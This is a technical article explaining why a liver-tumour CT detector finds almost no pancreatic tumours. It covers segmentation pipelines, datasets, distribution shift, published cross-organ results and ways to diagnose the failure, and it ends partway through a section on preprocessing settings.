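# Moving a medical imaging AI to a neighbouring organ: why a liver-tumour detector must be retrained for the pancreas

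## How a CT tumour detector works, and how the liver and pancreas differ

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional picture of the body. Radiologists use it to look for tumours in the abdomen, and over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks to do part of that work. A detector takes in a scan and marks suspected tumours. The term here covers the whole program, from adjusting the image to cleaning up the output. Many detectors cover a single organ, and researchers have studied the liver most. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning Approaches for Hepatopancreatic Tumor Segmentation* (Hussain, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) covers 84 studies of liver and pancreatic tumours, 62 of which dealt with the liver.

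A working liver-tumour detector can fail completely on the pancreas, even though the pancreas lies close to the liver and appears on the same scans. This is partly because of how a detector works and partly because of the anatomy. A hospital that wants to use its detector on the pancreas therefore needs it retrained or replaced.

### From scan to mask

A CT scan is a stack of slices, each a grid of 512 by 512 numbers. Each number gives the brightness, in Hounsfield units (HU), of one voxel, a box of tissue somewhat under a millimetre wide and often about a millimetre deep. Water is 0 on this scale, air is near −1,000 and fat is around −100. Soft organs and their tumours fall within a narrow band above zero. For most tumour scans, staff inject an iodine dye, which brightens each tissue according to how much blood reaches it and when. The contrast phase, the time after injection when the scan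 is taken, therefore affects how much a tumour stands out.

The detector first narrows the range of brightness, because bone and air take up most of the Hounsfield scale and reveal little about a liver tumour. *The Liver Tumor Segmentation Benchmark (LiTS)* (Bilic, Christ and colleagues, 2019) lists the choices that competing teams made in 2017. One team set everything below −150 HU to −150 and everything above 250 HU to 250, then rescaled that range to run from 0 to 255. Under this rule, a liver tumour at 65 HU becomes 137, and liver tissue 32 HU brighter becomes 157. A gap of 32 HU is the average between tumour and liver in the LiTS scans, according to *Liver tumor segmentation based on 3D convolutional neural network with dual scale*. Other teams used limits of −75 to 175 or −100 to 400. A network trained on scans rescaled by one rule gets misleading input from scans rescaled by another.

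A typical LiTS training scan has 432 slices, or about 113 million voxels, which is more than a 3D network can comfortably process at once. Detectors therefore cut the scan into patches. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019) describes nnU-Net, a tool that configures detectors automatically. nnU-Net works out its settings for each new dataset, and for the liver it uses patches of 128 voxels a side. The detector labels the patches one by one and joins the results. In the simplest design, nothing outside a patch can influence the labels inside it.

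The network that does the labelling is usually a U-Net, a design from 2015 that Hussain and colleagues still found dominant in their review. Its basic operation is the convolution, in which a small block of weights slides over the patch. At each position, the program multiplies the values under the block by the weights and adds up the products. A high sum means that the local pattern, such as an edge between dark and bright tissue, fits the weights. In the first half of the network, the encoder, convolutions alternate with steps that shrink the grid, so each later value summarises a larger piece of anatomy but locates it less exactly. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid to its original size. Skip connections copy fine detail from the encoder directly to the decoder. *Deep Learning for Pancreas Segmentation* (Moglia, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2024) singles them out as the key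 innovation of the U-Net. The network's output gives every voxel a probability for each label, such as 0.05 for background, 0.25 for liver and 0.70 for tumour, and the program assigns the most likely one.

Together, these labels form the segmentation mask, and most detectors then remove likely errors from it. Many LiTS teams grouped adjoining tumour voxels into connected pieces and deleted every piece outside the liver mask. nnU-Net has a related rule that keeps only the largest connected piece of a structure, which it applies if doing so improves results in tests on the training scans. Such rules remove false alarms when the target is the liver, but the liver-mask rule would delete a pancreatic tumour even if the network had correctly found it.

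### Training and scoring

A U-Net trained from scratch starts with random weights and acquires useful ones from scans that people have already labelled. For LiTS, a radiologist went through the scans slice by slice and marked tumour and healthy liver, and three further readers checked the result. During training the program runs the network on a patch, compares its probabilities with the human labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. One common loss, cross-entropy, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

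L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of voxels and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label at voxel i. A tumour voxel adds 1.61 to the sum if the network gives it a tumour probability of 0.2, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of patches.

Everything in a LiTS scan except the liver and its tumours is labelled "background", including the pancreas and any growths in it. Each training patch that contains pancreas therefore pushes the network's weights towards labelling that organ "background".

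Scoring a detector takes some care, because tumours are so small. A round tumour 2 cm across fills roughly 7,000 of the 113 million voxels in a typical scan. A program that labels the entire scan as background gets about 99.99 per cent of voxels right and finds nothing. Researchers therefore prefer the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted mask A and the true mask B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

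Suppose a tumour has 1,000 voxels and the detector marks 800, of which 600 lie inside the tumour. The Dice score is 2 × 600 / (800 + 1,000), or 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap.

Tumour-wise sensitivity is the fraction of real tumours that a detector finds. Because it counts whole tumours instead of voxels, it can differ widely from the Dice score. If a liver has one tumour of 10,000 voxels and four of 100 voxels each, a detector that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other four scores a Dice of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.2. In LiTS, Bilic and colleagues found that some of the best algorithms at outlining tumours were not good at detecting them. In the 2018 round, the best Dice score for tumours was 0.739, while the best detection method found 55 per cent of tumours.

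For a patient with a small cancer, sensitivity is the more important of the two measures, but it does not account for false alarms. It also depends on how much overlap is required to count a tumour as found, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same rule.

### The public datasets

Most research on this problem uses a few public datasets. LiTS provides liver scans, and KiTS, introduced in *The KiTS19 Challenge Data* (Heller, Sathianathen and colleagues, 2019), provides kidney scans. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, described in *A large annotated medical image dataset* (Simpson, Antonelli and colleagues, 2019), combines ten datasets totalling 2,633 images of organs from the brain to the prostate. Its liver task reuses the LiTS scans, and its pancreas task is the main public source of labelled pancreatic tumours. *MDMU-Net*, a pancreatic cancer study, gives the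 split of the pancreas scans shown below.

| Dataset | Scans | Labels | Patients and contrast phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS | 201 (131 training, 70 test) | Liver, liver tumour | Primary tumours and metastases from seven clinical sites; varied scanners and protocols |
| KiTS19 | 300 (210 public, 90 withheld) | Kidney, kidney tumour | Kidney surgery patients of one centre; late arterial phase |
| Decathlon, pancreas task | 420 (281 training, 139 test) | Pancreas, pancreatic mass (cyst or tumour) | Pancreatic surgery patients of one centre; portal venous phase |

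KiTS has since grown. The plan for its third edition, *2023 Kidney and Kidney Tumor Segmentation Challenge*, added scans from later contrast phases. *KiTS23 Lite*, a repackaged copy, holds 489 scans and labels cysts separately.

Two features of these collections affect any detector built on them. Each collection labels only its own organ, although the scans also show neighbouring organs. Nearly all the patients are also ill. Lesions appear in 194 of the 201 LiTS scans, and every patient in the pancreas set was about to have a mass removed. Developers therefore can't learn much from either set about false alarms in healthy people.

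### Two organs on the same scan

The liver is the largest solid organ in the body and averages about 1.6 litres in the LiTS training scans. Programs outline it almost perfectly; Hussain and colleagues report Dice scores of 0.96 to 0.97 for the whole organ. The pancreas is a thin, J-shaped gland deep in the abdomen. According to Moglia and colleagues, it takes up around 0.5 per cent of an abdominal CT volume, and most pancreatic tumours take up less than 0.1 per cent. Its shape and position vary a good deal from person to person.

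Fat helps a CT reader find the edge of an organ. Heller and colleagues could trace the border of the kidney with a cut-off at −30 HU, because the fat around it lies below −90 HU and the kidney above 0. The pancreas has fat around it too, but its head lies against the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The two have nearly the same brightness, so the border between them is hard for both programs and people to see.

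The tumours differ as well. Liver tumours may start in the organ, as hepatocellular carcinoma does, or spread to it from the bowel, breast or lung. They may be darker or brighter than the tissue around them. Half of the LiTS training scans contain three or more tumours. The best contrast phase for seeing a tumour depends on its type. Hepatocellular carcinoma typically brightens in the arterial phase, soon after the dye is injected, and fades in the portal venous phase, when the dye has reached the liver through the portal vein. Metastases from the bowel usually show best in that later phase, as dark spots in a bright liver.

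The main concern in the pancreas is ductal adenocarcinoma, the common and very lethal form of pancreatic cancer. It contains dense fibrous tissue and takes up little dye, so it normally appears as a dark patch in a brighter gland. This difference shows in the pancreatic phase, which *Imaging diagnosis and staging of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Elbanna, Jang and Kim, 2020) places at 40 to 50 seconds after injection. The Decathlon scans were taken 80 to 85 seconds after injection, which is closer to the usual phase for liver metastases than to the one radiologists add specially for the pancreas.

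Even so, small tumours from the two organs can look very similar once cropped from their surroundings. In *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) cropped 360 images of tumours under 2 cm from the liver, pancreas and kidneys, leaving only a thin rim of organ around each, and asked three expert radiologists to identify the organ. The radiologists did little better than chance. Neural networks trained on the same task did somewhat better. One reached a precision of about 60 per cent, compared with about a third for guessing, so the images evidently retain some trace of the organ, perhaps in the rim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difference between the organs is the contrast between tumour and background. Detectors rely on that contrast, so the similarity of the tumours helps less than one might expect when moving a detector from the liver to the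 pancreas.

Some pancreatic cancers show almost no contrast with the normal gland. Radiologists call these tumours isoattenuating because they absorb X-rays about as strongly as the tissue around them. Elbanna and colleagues put their share at 5.4 to 11 per cent of pancreatic ductal cancers, and at 27 per cent of those no larger than 2 cm. The contrast seems to be low because these tumours have fewer cancer cells, less dead tissue and more normal gland mixed in. Psar, Urban and colleagues (2021), in *Improvement of the Diagnosis of Isoattenuating Pancreatic Carcinomas*, found 21 such cases among 173 patients. In all 21, the tumour differed from the gland by less than 15 HU, which is under half the average difference between a liver tumour and the liver, and generally too small to see.

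Radiologists suspect these cancers from their effects on nearby structures. The pancreatic duct carries digestive juice along the length of the gland, and a tumour that squeezes it shut makes the duct swell upstream. In the study by Psar and colleagues, 86 per cent of the nearly invisible cancers came with a widened pancreatic or bile duct, and 76 per cent with a pancreatic duct that broke off abruptly. Only one of the 21 patients had no indirect sign. The group was small and came from one hospital, and because every patient had cancer, the figures do not show how often a duct is widened in people without it. Duct changes may also be absent when the tumour is in the uncinate process, a tongue of tissue at the lower end of the pancreatic head, because tumours there sit further from the ducts.

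In the liver, a detector can mostly look for a patch that differs from its surroundings. To find a pancreatic tumour of normal brightness, it must mark tissue that looks ordinary because a duct some distance away is too wide, and it can't learn that connection from the LiTS labels.

Even networks trained on pancreas scans segment pancreatic masses poorly. In *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon*, Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues (2022) report a median Dice score of 0.21 for these masses across the 19 competing teams, against 0.69 for the pancreas itself and 0.94 for the liver. The winner, nnU-Net, reached 0.52 on the masses. Antonelli and colleagues attribute the low scores to the very small difference in brightness between the mass and the gland.

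### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. We can classify these differences using x for an image and y for its correct labels.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the probability of a label given the image, P(y | x), does not. For example, a hospital that scans livers sooner after contrast injection gets images with different brightness values, but the rule for labelling a tumour stays the same.

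The frequency of disease, P(y), can also change while the appearance of healthy and diseased tissue stays the same. This is called prevalence shift. Suppose a detector flags 89 per cent of patients who have pancreatic cancer and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who do not, the figures Elbanna and colleagues give for CT in general. If 500 of 1,000 patients have cancer, it raises 445 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only ten do, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. About eleven of every twelve alarms are then false, even though the detector is no worse than before.

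Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same image, so that P(y | x) changes. For example, the same patch of a scan showing a dark mass in the head of the pancreas is "background" under the LiTS rules but "mass" under the Decathlon's pancreas rules. Cysts raise a milder form of this problem. The Decathlon's "mass" label includes pancreatic cysts, whereas the LiTS tumour label is only for abnormal growths and so excludes a simple fluid-filled cyst in the liver.

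A change of hospital brings mainly covariate and prevalence shift, which engineers can often reduce by adjusting the images or the alarm threshold. A change of organ also brings concept shift. Adjusting the images won't fix this, because the correct label has changed. A pancreatic tumour was correctly labelled "background" when the task was to find liver tumours, but now it must be labelled "tumour". The new rule has to come from labelled pancreatic tumours or from a model that has already learned from them.

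## Running the liver detector on the pancreas unchanged

The easiest test for a hospital is to run its liver detector unchanged on pancreas scans and count the tumours it finds. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in the same 2024 paper that compared cropped tumours from three organs. Their liver detectors found about three-quarters of small liver tumours and almost no small pancreatic ones.

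### The cross-organ test

The scans came from public collections: 118 with liver tumours from LiTS, 120 with pancreatic masses from the Decathlon and 120 with kidney tumours from KiTS. Chen and colleagues trained separate networks on each organ and then tested every network on all three. They counted only early-stage tumours, those under 2 cm across.

They prepared the scans of all three organs in the same way, with voxels 1 mm wide, brightness limits of −175 and 250 HU, and patches of 96 voxels a side. Mismatched brightness limits therefore can't explain the results. They also repeated the test with three network designs: a plain U-Net, nnU-Net and Swin UNETR. Swin UNETR's encoder is a transformer, which calculates how much each piece of the patch should influence the others.

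The figures below are tumour-wise sensitivities, in per cent, for networks trained only on real tumours. The U-Net results come from the main paper and the rest from the supplement by Chen and colleagues.

| Network | Training organ | Liver tumours found | Pancreatic tumours found | Kidney tumours found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Liver | 75.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| U-Net | Pancreas | 0.7 | 64.3 | 0 |
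| U-Net | Kidney | 0.1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| nnU-Net | Liver | 77.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| nnU-Net | Pancreas | 1.5 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
| nnU-Net | Kidney | 0.9 | 0.9 | 59.5 |
| Swin UNETR | Liver | 76.2 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Swin UNETR | Pancreas | 1.6 | 70.5 | 4.8 |
| Swin UNETR | Kidney | 0.6 | 0 | 69.0 |

The networks found between 50 and 77 per cent of the tumours in the organ they were trained on. On the other organs, the highest of the eighteen scores was 4.8 per cent, and five were zero. A newer design, Swin UNETR, did not help much. It was the best of the three designs on pancreatic tumours after training on the pancreas, but it found only 2.7 per cent of them after training on the liver.

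The difficulty of seeing pancreatic tumours can't be the main reason the liver detector fails on them. Networks trained on pancreas scans found about two-thirds of these tumours, so the scans contain enough information. The pancreas networks also found fewer than 2 per cent of liver tumours, even though those are easier to detect.

A radiologist using such a detector would get no warning of a missed pancreatic cancer, because the empty mask it outputs is also the correct output for a healthy pancreas. Engineers call this a silent failure. The detector may also mark a liver tumour correctly on the same scan, which would make the rest of its output look trustworthy.

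Chen and colleagues deleted any predicted tumour that lay outside "the respective organs", using organ outlines from another network, but they do not specify which organ's outline they applied in the cross-organ tests. If they kept only predictions inside the liver when testing a liver network on the pancreas, the deletion rule alone could have produced the zero. They probably did not, because nnU-Net and Swin UNETR were each credited with detecting a few pancreatic tumours, and those predictions must have survived the deletion. A hospital should still check whether its own detector has a liver-outline rule, and switch that rule off before a similar trial.

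### How much a score of zero proves

A detector that finds none of the tumours in a test might still find a few in a larger one. How many depends on the size of the test. Suppose the detector's true sensitivity is s and each tumour is an independent trial. The probability of missing all n tumours is then

(1 − s)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of s at which this probability falls to 0.05. Solving for s gives

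s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true sensitivity were higher than 3/n, the detector would miss all n cases less than one time in twenty.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many tumours they tested, but the pancreas total was probably 112. All 27 pancreas scores in the paper and its supplement, including those for other training methods, fit that total, and no smaller total fits them all. For example, 64.3 per cent is 72 out of 112, 2.7 per cent is 3 and 0.9 per cent is 1. Likewise, 42 is the smallest total that fits all the kidney scores. The liver total can't be worked out this way, because a score of 0.1 per cent implies at least 667 tumours, and a total that large fits almost any percentage.

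The liver U-Net found none of the 112 pancreatic tumours, which puts its sensitivity in the pancreas below about 2.7 per cent. If the real total was a multiple of 112, this upper limit would be lower. The pancreas U-Net found none of the kidney tumours either, but there were only 42 of them, so its sensitivity in the kidneys could be as high as 7 per cent.

The rule applies only when the detector finds nothing. If it finds one cancer, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Swin UNETR found 3 of 112, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of nearly 7 per cent. No hospital could use a detector that finds one cancer in fourteen, so the differences between the three networks have no practical importance.

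These bounds assume that the tumours are independent and resemble those in later scans. Two tumours in one patient are not fully independent, and all the pancreas scans came from one centre. A hospital with different scanners or patients would be safer running its own test. The test can be small when a detector performs this badly. If the detector misses all of 30 known pancreatic tumours, its sensitivity is probably below 10 per cent. If it misses all of ten, the upper bound is about 26 per cent, still well below the 64 to 71 per cent that the pancreas networks reached.

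### Why similar tumours did not help

The result seems to conflict with the paper's other main finding, that radiologists could hardly tell which organ a small tumour came from when they saw only a cropped image of it. Chen and colleagues also tested several computer classifiers on this task. For some, they reduced each tumour to 91 numbers describing its shape and texture, an approach called radiomics. One classifier, a support vector machine, identified the organ almost perfectly for tumours in its training set but did little better than chance on new ones.

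The other classifiers did somewhat better, though none was reliable. Recall is the share of an organ's tumours that the classifier assigns to that organ. Guessing among three organs gives a recall of about 33 per cent. On new tumours, two other radiomics classifiers, a random forest and AdaBoost, reached recalls of 54.9 and 49.5 per cent. Two image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, reached 55.6 and 61.1 per cent.

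The finding also covers fewer diseases than a liver detector has to handle. Chen and colleagues checked the similarity for four cancers, two that start in the liver, one in the pancreas (pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma) and one in the kidney (renal cell carcinoma). They did not check metastases from other organs, which LiTS also contains. In *Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis*, a review chapter from the same research group, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2024) treat the similarity as still needing validation. They also list poor transfer between organs as a known technical barrier, with lung and liver as their example.

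Even if the tumours were identical, a detector would not necessarily transfer. In the organ-naming study, someone had already found each tumour and cropped the image around it. A detector has to find the tumour first, which means separating it from everything else on the scan. Bayes' rule shows what this requires:

P(tumour | patch) / P = [P(patch | tumour) / P(patch | background)] × [P(tumour) / P]

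The left side is the odds that a patch contains a tumour. The organ-naming study concerns only P(patch | tumour), or how tumours look. The odds also depend on P(patch | background), or how often tumour-free tissue looks the same, and this can differ greatly between organs.

As an invented example, suppose half of all small tumours in either organ appear as a round dark spot. If only 1 in 100 tumour-free patches of liver contains such a spot, it is 50 times as common in tumour patches as in tumour-free ones, and a detector can safely mark it. Bowel, vessels and fat lie close together around the pancreas. If 1 in 4 tumour-free patches there contains a similar spot, it is only twice as common in tumour patches, and so is much weaker evidence of a tumour.

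A liver network has learned from scans in which the pancreas is labelled as background. The similarity between liver and pancreatic tumours can still be useful in training, and Chen and colleagues use it to make artificial pancreatic tumours from liver examples.

### Comparing a change of hospital

Some of the loss in performance in the cross-organ test might come from the change of hospital rather than the change of organ. The LiTS scans came from several clinical sites, while the pancreas scans came from a single centre that treated different patients and scanned at a fixed contrast phase. Studies that change only the source of the scans give an idea of how much of the loss this could explain.

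In *Large-Scale Multi-Center CT and MRI Segmentation of Pancreas with Deep Learning*, Zhang, Keles and colleagues (2024) trained a network, PanSegNet, to outline the pancreas. Its average Dice score was 0.883 in cross-validation on AbdomenCT-1K, a collection of 1,000 scans from 12 centres. They then ran it unchanged on three other public datasets, and it scored lower on all of them: 0.837 on BTCV, 0.809 on WORD and 0.788 on AMOS. Scores varied more than twice as much between patients on AMOS as on the original data, so the network did much worse on some scans than its average score suggests.

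*A Dual-Task Synergy-Driven Generalization Framework for Pancreatic Cancer Segmentation in CT Scans* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the best internal Dice score for the pancreas at 88.31 per cent and the external scores at 67 to 83.7 per cent. The 88.31 and the 83.7 match PanSegNet's results. The 67 does not appear among PanSegNet's CT scores and may come from one of two reviews that Li and colleagues also cite. If so, the range mixes different networks and datasets, and PanSegNet's own loss of 5 to 10 points is a better guide to how far scores fall on external data.

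Outlining a whole organ is easier than outlining a tumour, so the tumour experiments by Li and colleagues are more relevant here. They used 594 scans from the Decathlon and two Chinese hospitals. They trained on two of these sources and tested on the third, once with nnU-Net and once with a method they designed for unfamiliar scans. For comparison, they also trained and tested a network on each source alone. The table gives the Dice scores for pancreatic tumours.

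| Test scans | Trained on the same source | Trained on the other two, special method | Trained on the other two, nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu Province Hospital | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Renji Hospital | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Decathlon | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The special method lost only 4 points on average, but this figure is probably optimistic. Li and colleagues allowed for differences in how doctors draw tumour borders by using a different probability threshold for each test source, counting a voxel as tumour above 0.9 at Jiangsu, 0.7 for the Decathlon and 0.1 at Renji. A hospital receiving a new detector would need its own labelled scans to choose such a threshold. The nnU-Net column is closer to what happens when someone installs an ordinary detector at a new site, and its scores are clearly lower, though still well above zero.

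All these scores look poor partly because the correct outline of a tumour is uncertain. Li and colleagues cite a study in which two experienced clinicians outlined the same Decathlon tumours, and their outlines agreed with a Dice score of only 0.63.

The Decathlon was also the hardest test because its diseases differ. The two Chinese hospitals supplied mainly ductal adenocarcinomas. Li and colleagues count only 106 common cases of that cancer among the 281 Decathlon scans, and others show cystic or neuroendocrine tumours. In one failed case, the network picked up the contours of the mass but labelled almost none of it as tumour, which Li and colleagues attribute to its unfamiliar texture. A change of disease within one organ can cause a near-complete miss in an individual patient, even when the average score holds up.

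Dice scores are not directly comparable with the sensitivities in the cross-organ table. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that answer questions about CT scans, provides more comparable figures. Its developers trained an nnU-Net on their own tumour labels and tested it on an external dataset, where it found 76.9 per cent of pancreatic tumours no larger than 2 cm and 79.6 per cent of liver tumours of that size. The nnU-Net that Chen and colleagues trained on the liver found 1.8 per cent of small pancreatic tumours. The training sets differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the organ exactly. But the *DeepTumorVQA* result shows that a network with pancreatic tumours in its training data can find most small ones in scans from an unfamiliar source, so the change of source in the cross-organ test probably explains at most a small part of the failure.

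A change in the type of image can reduce accuracy more than a change of hospital. *CrossPan* (2026) tests networks that outline the pancreas on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where the scanner's settings, known as the sequence, determine which tissues look bright. In one test on a sequence absent from training, a 3D U-Net had a Dice score of 0.13 and nnU-Net had 0.53. Training on images with randomly altered textures raised nnU-Net's score to 0.61. CT is less affected because the Hounsfield scale fixes the brightness of water and air, although contrast phase still varies. The choice of network and training method made a large difference in the MRI test, but all three designs failed in the cross-organ test.

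Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the three-organ test, so the percentages come from one team and one set of scans. The closest later work, *Advancing Generalizable Tumor Segmentation with Anomaly Aware Open Vocabulary Attention Maps* (Jiang, Zhang and Yang, 2025), covers seven tumour categories in four datasets. Its zero-shot tests use tumour types for which the model had no labelled examples. But the model was built for that purpose, so its results are weak evidence of how an ordinary liver detector would perform if a hospital ran it unchanged.

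## Finding out why the detector misses pancreatic tumours

Several different failures can produce a sensitivity near zero. The network may have marked the tumour, and a later clean-up step deleted the mark. It may have given the tumour a raised probability that was still below the detection threshold, or it may not have responded at all. Finding the cause matters because an engineer can switch off a clean-up rule in minutes, whereas retraining requires labelled scans and often weeks of work.

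The five likely causes are output rules, labels, context, preprocessing, and differences in disease signs and contrast phase. They appear below in the order an engineer would check them. Experiments have largely ruled out preprocessing as the reason for the zeros in the cross-organ test. The evidence on labels and context is less direct because nobody appears to have varied them separately.

### Output rules

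Some liver detectors still delete everything outside the liver mask, as many LiTS entries did. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud, 2026) describes a recent example. The pipeline keeps the largest connected piece of predicted liver, fills any holes in it, deletes all tumour voxels outside it and then drops remaining tumours smaller than 50 voxels. The voxels are 1.5 mm wide, so the size limit removes findings less than about 7 mm across.

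nnU-Net's largest-piece rule can have the same effect without anyone having chosen it. For LiTS, Isensee and colleagues report that the software switched the rule on for liver and tumour taken together. The liver is far larger than any tumour, so the rule deletes every finding that does not touch it. The benefit was small. On the Decathlon's version of the liver data, clean-up raised the tumour Dice score from 0.656 to 0.660.

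Other rules leave a margin around the liver. *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained liver networks on artificial tumours. Its released code widens the liver outline by 30 voxels, then deletes anything outside it. On a typical Decathlon pancreas scan, that is about 24 mm within a slice and 75 mm across slices. The rule might keep a tumour in the head of the pancreas, near the liver, but delete one in the tail. The hospital would then get a low score rather than a zero, and might not suspect the rule.

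Such a margin also matters for the cross-organ test, in which Chen and colleagues deleted predictions outside an organ they did not name. If that organ was the liver, a few pancreatic findings could still have fallen within the margin. But other results in the same tables make the liver unlikely. Chen and colleagues further trained some networks on artificial pancreatic tumours modelled on liver tumours, and these networks found 56 to 70 per cent of the real pancreatic tumours. If the team used the same deletion rule throughout, as seems likely, the rule can't have removed everything outside the liver.

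Some pipelines restrict the input instead of the output. Early LiTS entries often located the liver, cropped the scan around it and searched only the crop. The network then receives little or none of the pancreas, so switching off the output rule changes nothing. The engineer has to remove the crop as well, save the network's probabilities before any clean-up, and compare them with the final mask.

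### Labels outside the liver

If the raw output is also empty, the training labels are the next possible cause to check. By Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud's voxel counts, the liver and its tumours fill only a little over 2 per cent of the liver scans, and the rest is labelled "background".

A short calculation shows what this does during training. The network computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities p. With cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss for label k is

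∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a LiTS patient also has a pancreatic tumour. The recorded label there is "background", so y for "tumour" is 0 and the slope equals the tumour probability itself. At a probability of 0.7 training pushes the tumour score down hard, and at 0.01 it pushes gently, but it never pushes the score up.

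Few LiTS patients are likely to have a second tumour in the pancreas, so this direct contradiction is probably rare. Far more often, the background voxel is healthy pancreas, bowel or stomach, and "not tumour" is the correct label. But the tumour label never occurs outside the liver in any training scan, so a network can suppress it everywhere else with almost no penalty, and doing so avoids false alarms on bowel and blood vessels.

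It is unknown how much of the failure comes from the labels, but some developers do work around missing ones. In *From Adult Renal Masses to Pediatric Wilms Tumors*, de Boer, Buser and colleagues (2026) wanted to build a kidney network for adult MRI scans but had labels only for kidneys that contained a tumour. They expected the unlabelled kidney on the other side to distort the loss, so they trained a temporary network on crops of the labelled kidneys, used it to fill in the missing labels, and trained the final network on the completed set. They did not train a network on the incomplete labels for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

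Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud found that a network can label even an obvious liver tumour as "background". This happened in two of their 19 test scans, both with dark, high-contrast tumours. In one of these scans, the difference in brightness between tumour and liver was 3.65 times the noise, yet the predicted liver covered only 1 per cent of the tumour. Each voxel can have only one label, so a high "background" score prevents the network from labelling it "tumour". Filling the hole in the predicted liver raised the liver's Dice score from 0.82 to 0.95 but did not recover the tumour. The problem should be worse for a tumour in the pancreas, where every training label was "background".

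A direct test would compare two liver networks trained on the same scans, one in the normal way and one with the loss calculated only inside the liver. If the second network found more pancreatic tumours, the labels would be at least part of the cause. The second network would probably also mark a lot of healthy bowel, because it was never trained on what to ignore there. Loss functions for partial labels, used in the retraining step, are designed to reduce both missed tumours and false positives.

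### The tissue around the tumour

The network may have learned to find a dark spot surrounded by liver rather than a tumour. A tumour 2 cm across fills less than half a per cent of an input patch 96 mm wide, and in LiTS the tissue immediately around a labelled tumour is nearly always liver.

The experiment with artificial tumours is the best evidence that appearance was not the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues trained their tumour generator only on liver tumours, placed the artificial tumours in scans of healthy pancreases, and used those scans for further training. The Swin UNETR network trained this way found 69.6 per cent of small pancreatic tumours, compared with 70.5 per cent after training on real ones. The gap was larger for the plain U-Net, which found 56.3 per cent after training on artificial tumours and 64.3 per cent after training on real ones. Artificial tumours that looked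 like liver tumours were therefore nearly as useful as real pancreatic ones, once they were placed in the pancreas and labelled "tumour". But the artificial scans changed the surroundings and the labels at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Even within one organ, a detector can miss a tumour because of its surroundings. Chen and colleagues show images of kidney tumours that networks trained on real cases missed because the tumours lay on or beyond the kidney's border. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such misses happen.

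De Boer and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment, keeping the organ the same and changing the disease. They tested their adult kidney network on 45 children with Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer absent from the training data. The median Dice score was 0.85, against 0.86 for adult tumours. A network trained on children reached 0.90. Five of the children scored zero, and in three of those the network marked neither kidney nor tumour. All three were under ten months old, so their small anatomy may have been the reason.

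The comparison with the pancreas is only a rough one, because the scans were MRI and the childhood tumours were easier to spot, with a median volume of 200 ml against 15 ml for the adult ones. Even so, the network kept most of its performance on a new disease in the same organ, but missed almost all similar-looking tumours in a new organ. Context and labels are therefore a more likely explanation than disease.

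An engineer can test the effect of context more directly by copying a liver tumour that the detector finds and pasting it into both another part of the liver and the pancreas. The edges should be blended the same way in both places. If the detector finds the copy in the liver but misses the one in the pancreas, the location or the surrounding tissue caused the miss. If it misses both, the editing may have spoiled the image.

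### Preprocessing

Preprocessing is easy to suspect because the correct settings really do differ between the organs. nnU-Net calculates its brightness settings only from voxels labelled as the organ or its tumours. It cuts off the darkest and brightest 0.5 per cent of those values, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

rescaled value = (clipped HU − mean) / standard deviation

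Isensee and colleagues publish the settings for both Decathlon tasks. The patch sizes are those of the full-resolution 3D network.

| Setting | Liver | Pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness limits | −17 to 201 HU | −96 to 215 HU |
| Mean | 99.40 | 77.99 |
| Standard deviation | 39.36 | 75.40 |
| Voxel size | 1 × 0.77 × 0.77 mm | 2.5 × 0.80 × 0.80 mm |
| Patch in voxels | 128 × 128 × 128 | 40 × 224 × 224 |
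| Patch in millimetres | 128 × 98 × 98 | 100 × 179 × 179 |

The next table applies these settings to five tissues. The HU values for duct fluid, tumour and gland are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Tissue | HU | Liver settings | Pancreas settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fat | −100 | −2.96 | −2.31 |
| Inflamed fat | −50 | −2.96 | −1.70 |
| Fluid in the pancreatic duct | 10 | −2.27 | −0.90 |
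| Pancreatic tumour | 60 | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| Normal pancreas | 90 | −0.24 | 0.16 |

The liver settings erase the difference between normal and inflamed fat. Both lie below −17 HU, so both become −17 and then −2.96, and the network cannot separate them. The difference is useful because fat around the pancreas becomes brighter when it is inflamed or when a tumour grows into it.

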